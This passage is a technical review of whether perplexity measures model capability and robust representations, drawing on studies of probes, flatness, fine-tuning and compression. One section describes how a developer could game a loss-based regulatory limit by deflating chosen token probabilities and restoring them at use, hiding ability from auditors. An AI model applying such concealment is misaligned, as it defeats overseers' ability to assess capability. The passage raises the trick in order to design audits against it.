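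Some of the mismatch could come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact, and that testing on code makes recent models look better because developers now train them on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that the held-out sample is small, and that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov's results count against the point about code, at least for open-weight models, because tests on web pages and on code led to much the same conclusion. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it striking that OpenAI's losses broadly agree with the models' apparent performance in real use, since loss doesn't measure whether a model can solve problems.

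#### Comparing developers, and gaming the measure

A common limit on loss would require measuring every model's loss on the same scale. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two developers' models each have a total loss of 200 nats on the same stretch of code. If one tokenizer produces 250 tokens and the other 300, the losses are 0.80 and 0.67 nats per token. The second model would already be below Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, although the two predict the code equally well. Measuring loss in bits per byte would solve this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

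Deliberate gaming of perplexity is harder to rule out. Ivanov and Larsen et al. both describe a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Something similar happened by accident with Paloma's C4 model, whose perplexity was very high on LaTeX papers but low on ordinary scientific prose.

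A less obvious trick could be enough to keep a model within a limit. If a model with a loss of 0.65 nats gave one token in a hundred a probability about 22,000 times too low, its measured loss would rise to about 0.75. A developer who knew which tokens were affected could correct their probabilities whenever the model was used. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out any ability its developer has hidden.

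They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, especially if it also restricted progress in training methods. Otherwise developers could accumulate better methods while the limit was in force, then catch up quickly once it was relaxed.

Auditors would also have to judge cases where nobody was clearly cheating. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a developer switches from training its models to predict the next token to training them to fill in hidden tokens. The loss reported for such a model would be an upper bound. For MDLM on news sentences, the measured gap between the bound and the actual loss was at least 0.17 nats, which is more than the current yearly drop in OpenAI's loss on its own code.

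## Does low perplexity across domains show that the learned representations are robust?

Perplexity measures only a model's output probabilities, so it can't show directly whether the model's representations are robust. In the standard baseline from Sahoo and colleagues, the representations are lists of 768 numbers, one per token, that each layer passes to the next. The model converts them into probabilities only after the last layer.

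To test whether representations are robust, a researcher first has to say what they should stay useful for when the text changes. The most direct test is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher might train a probe to recognise favourable sentences in film reviews, leave the language model unchanged, and apply the probe to financial reports. If it still works, the model encodes favourable sentences in much the same way in both domains. Another test is to fine-tune the whole network on a task in one domain and test it on the same task in another. A researcher can also test behaviour alone by rewording a question without changing its meaning and checking whether the answer stays the same.

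A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites several studies in which trained models encoded answers that their outputs did not express, so a probe can succeed where the model's own answers fail. A probe's success can also mislead, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. Researchers check for this with control tasks, such as training the same probe on arbitrary labels.

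### Identical predictions from different networks

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe two small networks that make the same predictions in different ways. Each training string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. The researchers hide one bracket in each string, and the network has to predict it. If a string of six has three opening and two closing brackets visible, the hidden one must be closing.

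One network predicts hidden brackets by counting. Two neurons are enough to compute the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other network has many neurons with random weights, and its output layer combines their outputs to make the prediction. Both networks predict every hidden bracket correctly, so no score based on these predictions can distinguish them.

The difference matters when the networks have to learn a new task by changing only their output layer. The task is to state the imbalance in any string of brackets, including one with five opening brackets and one closing bracket. Liu and colleagues proved that the counting network learns this perfectly from n labelled examples with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for ten examples. This guarantee doesn't extend to the random network, whose neurons don't track the count.

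Two models with equal perplexity can differ even more, because perplexity depends only on average loss, and the models can do well on different parts of a text. Two networks could also make identical predictions for every token in the seven-dataset suite and still make different predictions for computer code, which the suite lacks.

Low perplexity does support a weaker conclusion. If a model has little excess loss on physics papers, its activations must contain most of the information needed to predict the next token in them. Testing on more domains extends this to more kinds of text. But another task may need information that barely helps predict the next token. It may also need information in a form that a simple classifier can use, which low perplexity doesn't guarantee.

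### Equal loss, unequal transfer

To see whether trained models differ in this way, Liu and colleagues needed models with nearly the same loss. They generated text from known rules, which let them calculate its entropy, and trained models to fill in hidden tokens until almost no excess loss remained. Some of the text came from a random grammar and some from a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states and produces a token in each. The most realistic text came from Meta's language model OPT, limited to its 2,000 most common tokens.

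They found three ways to change how well a model did on later tasks while its loss stayed almost the same:

- Training for longer after the loss had levelled off raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the Markov text.
- Using a larger model raised the accuracy of probes by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.
- Adding a training objective designed to spoil transfer lowered accuracy by about 7 points on two grammar tasks.

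The table gives the scores for those two tasks, in which a probe must identify the grammatical category of a given part of a sentence.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose representations are just the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, but probes do worst on it. So even perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a model encodes the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use.

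Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They measure flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A lower trace means a flatter solution. On another grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the deliberately spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The counting network is the flattest of the solutions to the bracket task.

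Training can favour flat solutions because text is never fully predictable. Even after the average loss reaches its minimum, each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Liu and colleagues proved that, under stochastic gradient descent (the basic training algorithm), these pushes gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions with the same loss. This would explain why longer training helps. Larger networks contain smaller ones as special cases, so they have flatter solutions available.

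It is less certain that flatness causes better transfer in practice. The experiments with attention-based models found a correlation, and they used AdamW rather than the algorithm in the proof. The grammar and Markov tasks used text from the same source as the training text, so they show how usable the representations are, but not whether they stay usable in a different domain. The effects were also clearest in models with almost no excess loss, whereas models trained on real web text still have some.

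The order of training can also leave lasting differences. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compared small models that learned an artificial grammar from scratch with models that first learned only one part of it, keeping the total amount of training the same. Within each group, the models had different random starting weights. After learning the full grammar, the models that had started with one part encoded strings from that part more similarly to one another than the models trained from scratch did. The final losses were not always equal, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

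### Higher perplexity with better features

Sahoo and colleagues also tested representations directly. They trained an autoregressive model and a BERT model on C4. BERT models learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They made a third model by training the BERT model a little further as a masked diffusion model, then fine-tuned all three on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests. GLUE includes CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and RTE, where it judges whether one statement follows from another.

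| Model | Perplexity on C4 | Average on GLUE | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 22 | 74.88 | 33.43 | 47.29 |
| BERT | at most 78 | 81.62 | 54.81 | 61.37 |
| BERT with diffusion training | at most 35 | 82.06 | 57.69 | 62.09 |

The model with the lowest perplexity has the worst average by almost seven points. Slack in the perplexity bounds is unlikely to explain this. The diffusion-trained model's loss is up to 0.46 nats above the autoregressive model's. That is nearly three times the slack of 0.17 nats that a later study measured for MDLM on news sentences in windows of the same length.

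But these models differ in more than their training objective. BERT can use the whole sentence at every position, which is a large advantage for comparing two statements, whatever the model learned in training. CoLA and RTE account for 58% of the gap, and the autoregressive model's score on RTE is no better than guessing, which suggests that fine-tuning failed there. Sahoo and colleagues used mostly default fine-tuning settings for all the models, and other settings might have suited the autoregressive model better.

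The two BERT models make a cleaner comparison because they have the same design and differ only in the extra training, which was less than 1% of the original amount. The extra training lowered the bound on the loss by 0.80 nats but raised the GLUE average by only 0.44 points, and three of the nine scores fell. Ordinary BERT training hides a fixed share of the tokens, so the extra training probably taught the model mainly to predict tokens when most of a passage is hidden, which matters a great deal for the perplexity bound but very little for classifying complete sentences.

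None of these results tests robustness to a new domain. The perplexities are measured on held-out text from C4, the training corpus, and each GLUE task uses the same kind of text for fine-tuning and testing.

### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

Among models of different sizes, lower perplexity usually goes with better results after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether this holds when the size is fixed. They made 50 versions of a model with 1 billion parameters by continuing its training with varied objectives, mixtures of sources, and ways of selecting and labelling documents. They fine-tuned each version on three kinds of task and compared all 1,225 pairs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before fine-tuning, correctly predicted which version in a pair would do better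 afterwards.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with documents supplied | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches of text | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on document questions, given five examples | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Ordinary perplexity, measured on the Pile, did worse than chance. Always choosing the version with the higher perplexity would have been right in 62% to 67% of cases. The most likely cause is the mixture of training objectives. Some versions were trained to fill in hidden stretches of text, which probably helped them with fine-tuning but not with predicting the next token. The result is therefore a reason against comparing models with different objectives, as the GLUE table does, but it doesn't show that perplexity is this misleading among models that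 were all trained to predict the next token.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five measures, including ordinary perplexity. It still selected the wrong version in about a quarter of cases, and it was wrong more often when the two versions were close.

Training a model for longer on the same objective can also make it better before fine-tuning but worse afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, a copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of following instructions and 2% lower on a set of science questions, roughly level with a copy trained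 on 1.5 trillion tokens.

These copies came from a single training run whose learning rate changed over time, so they differed in more than the amount of training. In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training models with 15 to 90 million parameters on C4 for 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They added the same amount of random noise to every model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on C4. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Beyond a certain amount of training, this growing sensitivity outweighed the better starting point that longer training provided.

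They did not find the problem in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have been trained long enough for it to appear.

This result is also related to flatness. Adding small random noise of equal variance to every weight raises the expected loss in proportion to the trace of the Hessian, so the two studies measure much the same property. Yet longer training made models flatter in Liu and colleagues' experiments and more sensitive to noise in Springer and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Liu and colleagues used unlimited artificial text and models whose loss had stopped falling, while Springer and colleagues used web text and models that were still improving. Both results show that loss alone doesn't determine how well a model adapts.

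### Confidence and accuracy

Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models on the text used for the test, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse the simplest case. A model answers yes-or-no questions, is right in a share a of cases, and always gives the same probability c to the answer it prefers. Its loss is then

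loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln (1 − c)

In this invented example, the least accurate model has the best perplexity.

| Model | Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| B | 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| C | 90% | 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

Model A is usually right but assigns its answers a probability only slightly above one half. Model C is more accurate than B, but its loss on each mistake is 6.9 nats.

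Dividing a model's raw output scores by a constant, called a temperature, changes its confidence but not its representations or which answer it prefers. If a researcher adjusted each model's temperature so that its confidence matched its accuracy, the perplexities would be 1.22 for A, 1.53 for B and 1.38 for C, which ranks the models in the same order as their accuracies. Part of a gap in perplexity on unfamiliar text may therefore come from overconfidence that adjusting the temperature can correct, rather than from the representations.

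Veličković and colleagues found a real example of this problem after a distribution shift. They trained a small model on strings of up to 16 bits to predict whether the number of ones was odd, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, the copies' log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were almost always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

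Their main theorem concerns a different weakness, which is that an average over a long text can make a single error almost invisible. The task is to copy a string of bits exactly, and the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is an autoregressive model that uses attention, and its way of encoding positions meets a technical condition called compactness, which most common methods satisfy.
- It always outputs the more probable bit.
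- There is an endless sequence of bits for which the model correctly copies every opening stretch, giving each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.
- No probability falls below some fixed minimum.

Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly with a loss below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is nearly certain about the first sequence, γ is close to zero, and so is the loss on the string it copies wrongly.

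The proof relies on the fact that changing one bit of a very long input hardly changes such a model's output. Suppose a model copies 10,000 zeros correctly, giving each a probability of 0.999. If one zero in the input becomes a one, the model still outputs 10,000 zeros, so its copy is wrong, and it gives the correct bit at that position a probability of 0.001. That mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.0007 to the average over 10,000 bits, so the perplexity rises only from 1.0010 to 1.0017.

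Veličković and colleagues observed the same trend in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As strings of zeros ending in a one got longer, the model became unable to copy them, while its perplexity on them approached its perplexity on zeros alone.

The theorem proves that such strings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. It also concerns loss computed with the model's own output as context, whereas a normal perplexity test supplies the real text. However, a robustness test should catch failures caused by one small change to the input, and a model with a near-perfect average can still have them.

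### Losing the meaning of rare words

Compressed models are a more practical example. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 openly available models in increasingly compressed versions, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. They asked each version to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. For some models, they also measured perplexity on WikiText-2 at each level of compression. The perplexity curves for two of these, Granite-4.0-H-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, nearly coincide when plotted as changes from each original model.

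| | Granite-4.0-H-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before compression | 11.80 | 7.71 |
| Perplexity of the most compressed version | 17.42 | 11.16 |
| Rise in loss (nats) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Rare words defined correctly before compression | 84.4% | 89.7% |
| Rare words defined correctly by the most compressed version | 47.6% | 86.5% |

After compression, Granite lost 43.6% of its correct definitions and Qwen only 3.6%, although their perplexity rose by almost the same proportion. Granite still included the requested words in its sentences almost as often as before. For example, the original model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed version answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but included it in a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

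Granite got only 12% worse at defining common words, which could be due to chance. A model can easily get worse at rare words without much change in its WikiText perplexity, since rare words hardly affect the average.

These two models differ in size and design and started with different perplexities, so the comparison does not hold perplexity constant. Across nine sets of compressed models, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. Perplexity therefore ranked the models well by how much they had lost, but it was a poor measure of the size of each loss.

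The definitions test measures behaviour, so it doesn't show what happened inside the models. For evidence about activations, Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duan, who tracked features in Gemma-2-2B. These features are recurring activation patterns that a second network had learned to identify. Storing each weight in 7 bits lowered the model's perplexity but degraded 18.7% of its active features.

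### Do ordinary models differ this much?

Many of these counterexamples come from unusual models. Few developers would add an objective designed to spoil transfer, or train a model on thousands of tokens per parameter and then rely on its behaviour after fine-tuning without checking it. *LLMs on the Line* gives a reason to expect smaller differences among ordinary models, because models trained on the same data to a similar loss had closely matched losses on later tasks, even when their designs differed. It also cites 2022 work by Awadalla and colleagues, in which the relationship between accuracies on different comprehension tests after fine-tuning did not depend on the type of architecture.

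This is a good argument for using loss as a practical guide when the data and the objective are the same. It is weaker evidence about representations, because task losses, like perplexity, depend only on a model's outputs. *LLMs on the Line* does not settle whether different designs converge on similar solutions.

Researchers usually claim robustness for a new objective or design, such as MDLM's unmasking or the input tokens of Batley and Saha, and the argument is also weakest in these cases. Zeng and colleagues found perplexity misleading when objectives varied, and *LLMs on the Line* tested only a few designs, all of which predict the next token.

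### Tests that would support the claim

Consider the suggestion that MDLM is more robust than the autoregressive baseline on scientific papers. A direct test could use the existing models:

1. Choose a property that people can label in both web pages and papers, such as whether a sentence reports a cause.
2. Freeze both models and train the same simple probe on activations from web pages, choosing the layer by its accuracy on other web pages.
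3. Apply the probes to papers without further training.
4. Compare each probe's accuracy on papers with what its accuracy on web pages would predict, as in measurements of effective robustness.

If MDLM's probe did better than predicted and the baseline's did not, that would be evidence that MDLM's representations are robust for this property and this change of domain. The seven-dataset suite includes AG News, whose topic labels would allow a similar test on news with little extra work.

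Several controls would make the result more convincing. Training a probe on arbitrary labels would show how much the classifier could learn by itself. A classifier that uses only word counts would show whether the task needs the model's representations. Because MDLM can use text on both sides of a word, researchers should give both models a summary of the whole sentence, or train a version of MDLM that uses only earlier text. Repeating the test with several training runs would show whether any difference is larger than chance variation.

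For fine-tuning, researchers would train both models on labelled web text and test them on labelled papers. They should tune the learning rate separately for each model, since the damage Springer and colleagues found depends on that rate. Testing skills that the fine-tuning examples don't cover would also help, by measuring how much each model forgets.

A test of rewording should measure accuracy as well as consistency, because a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent.
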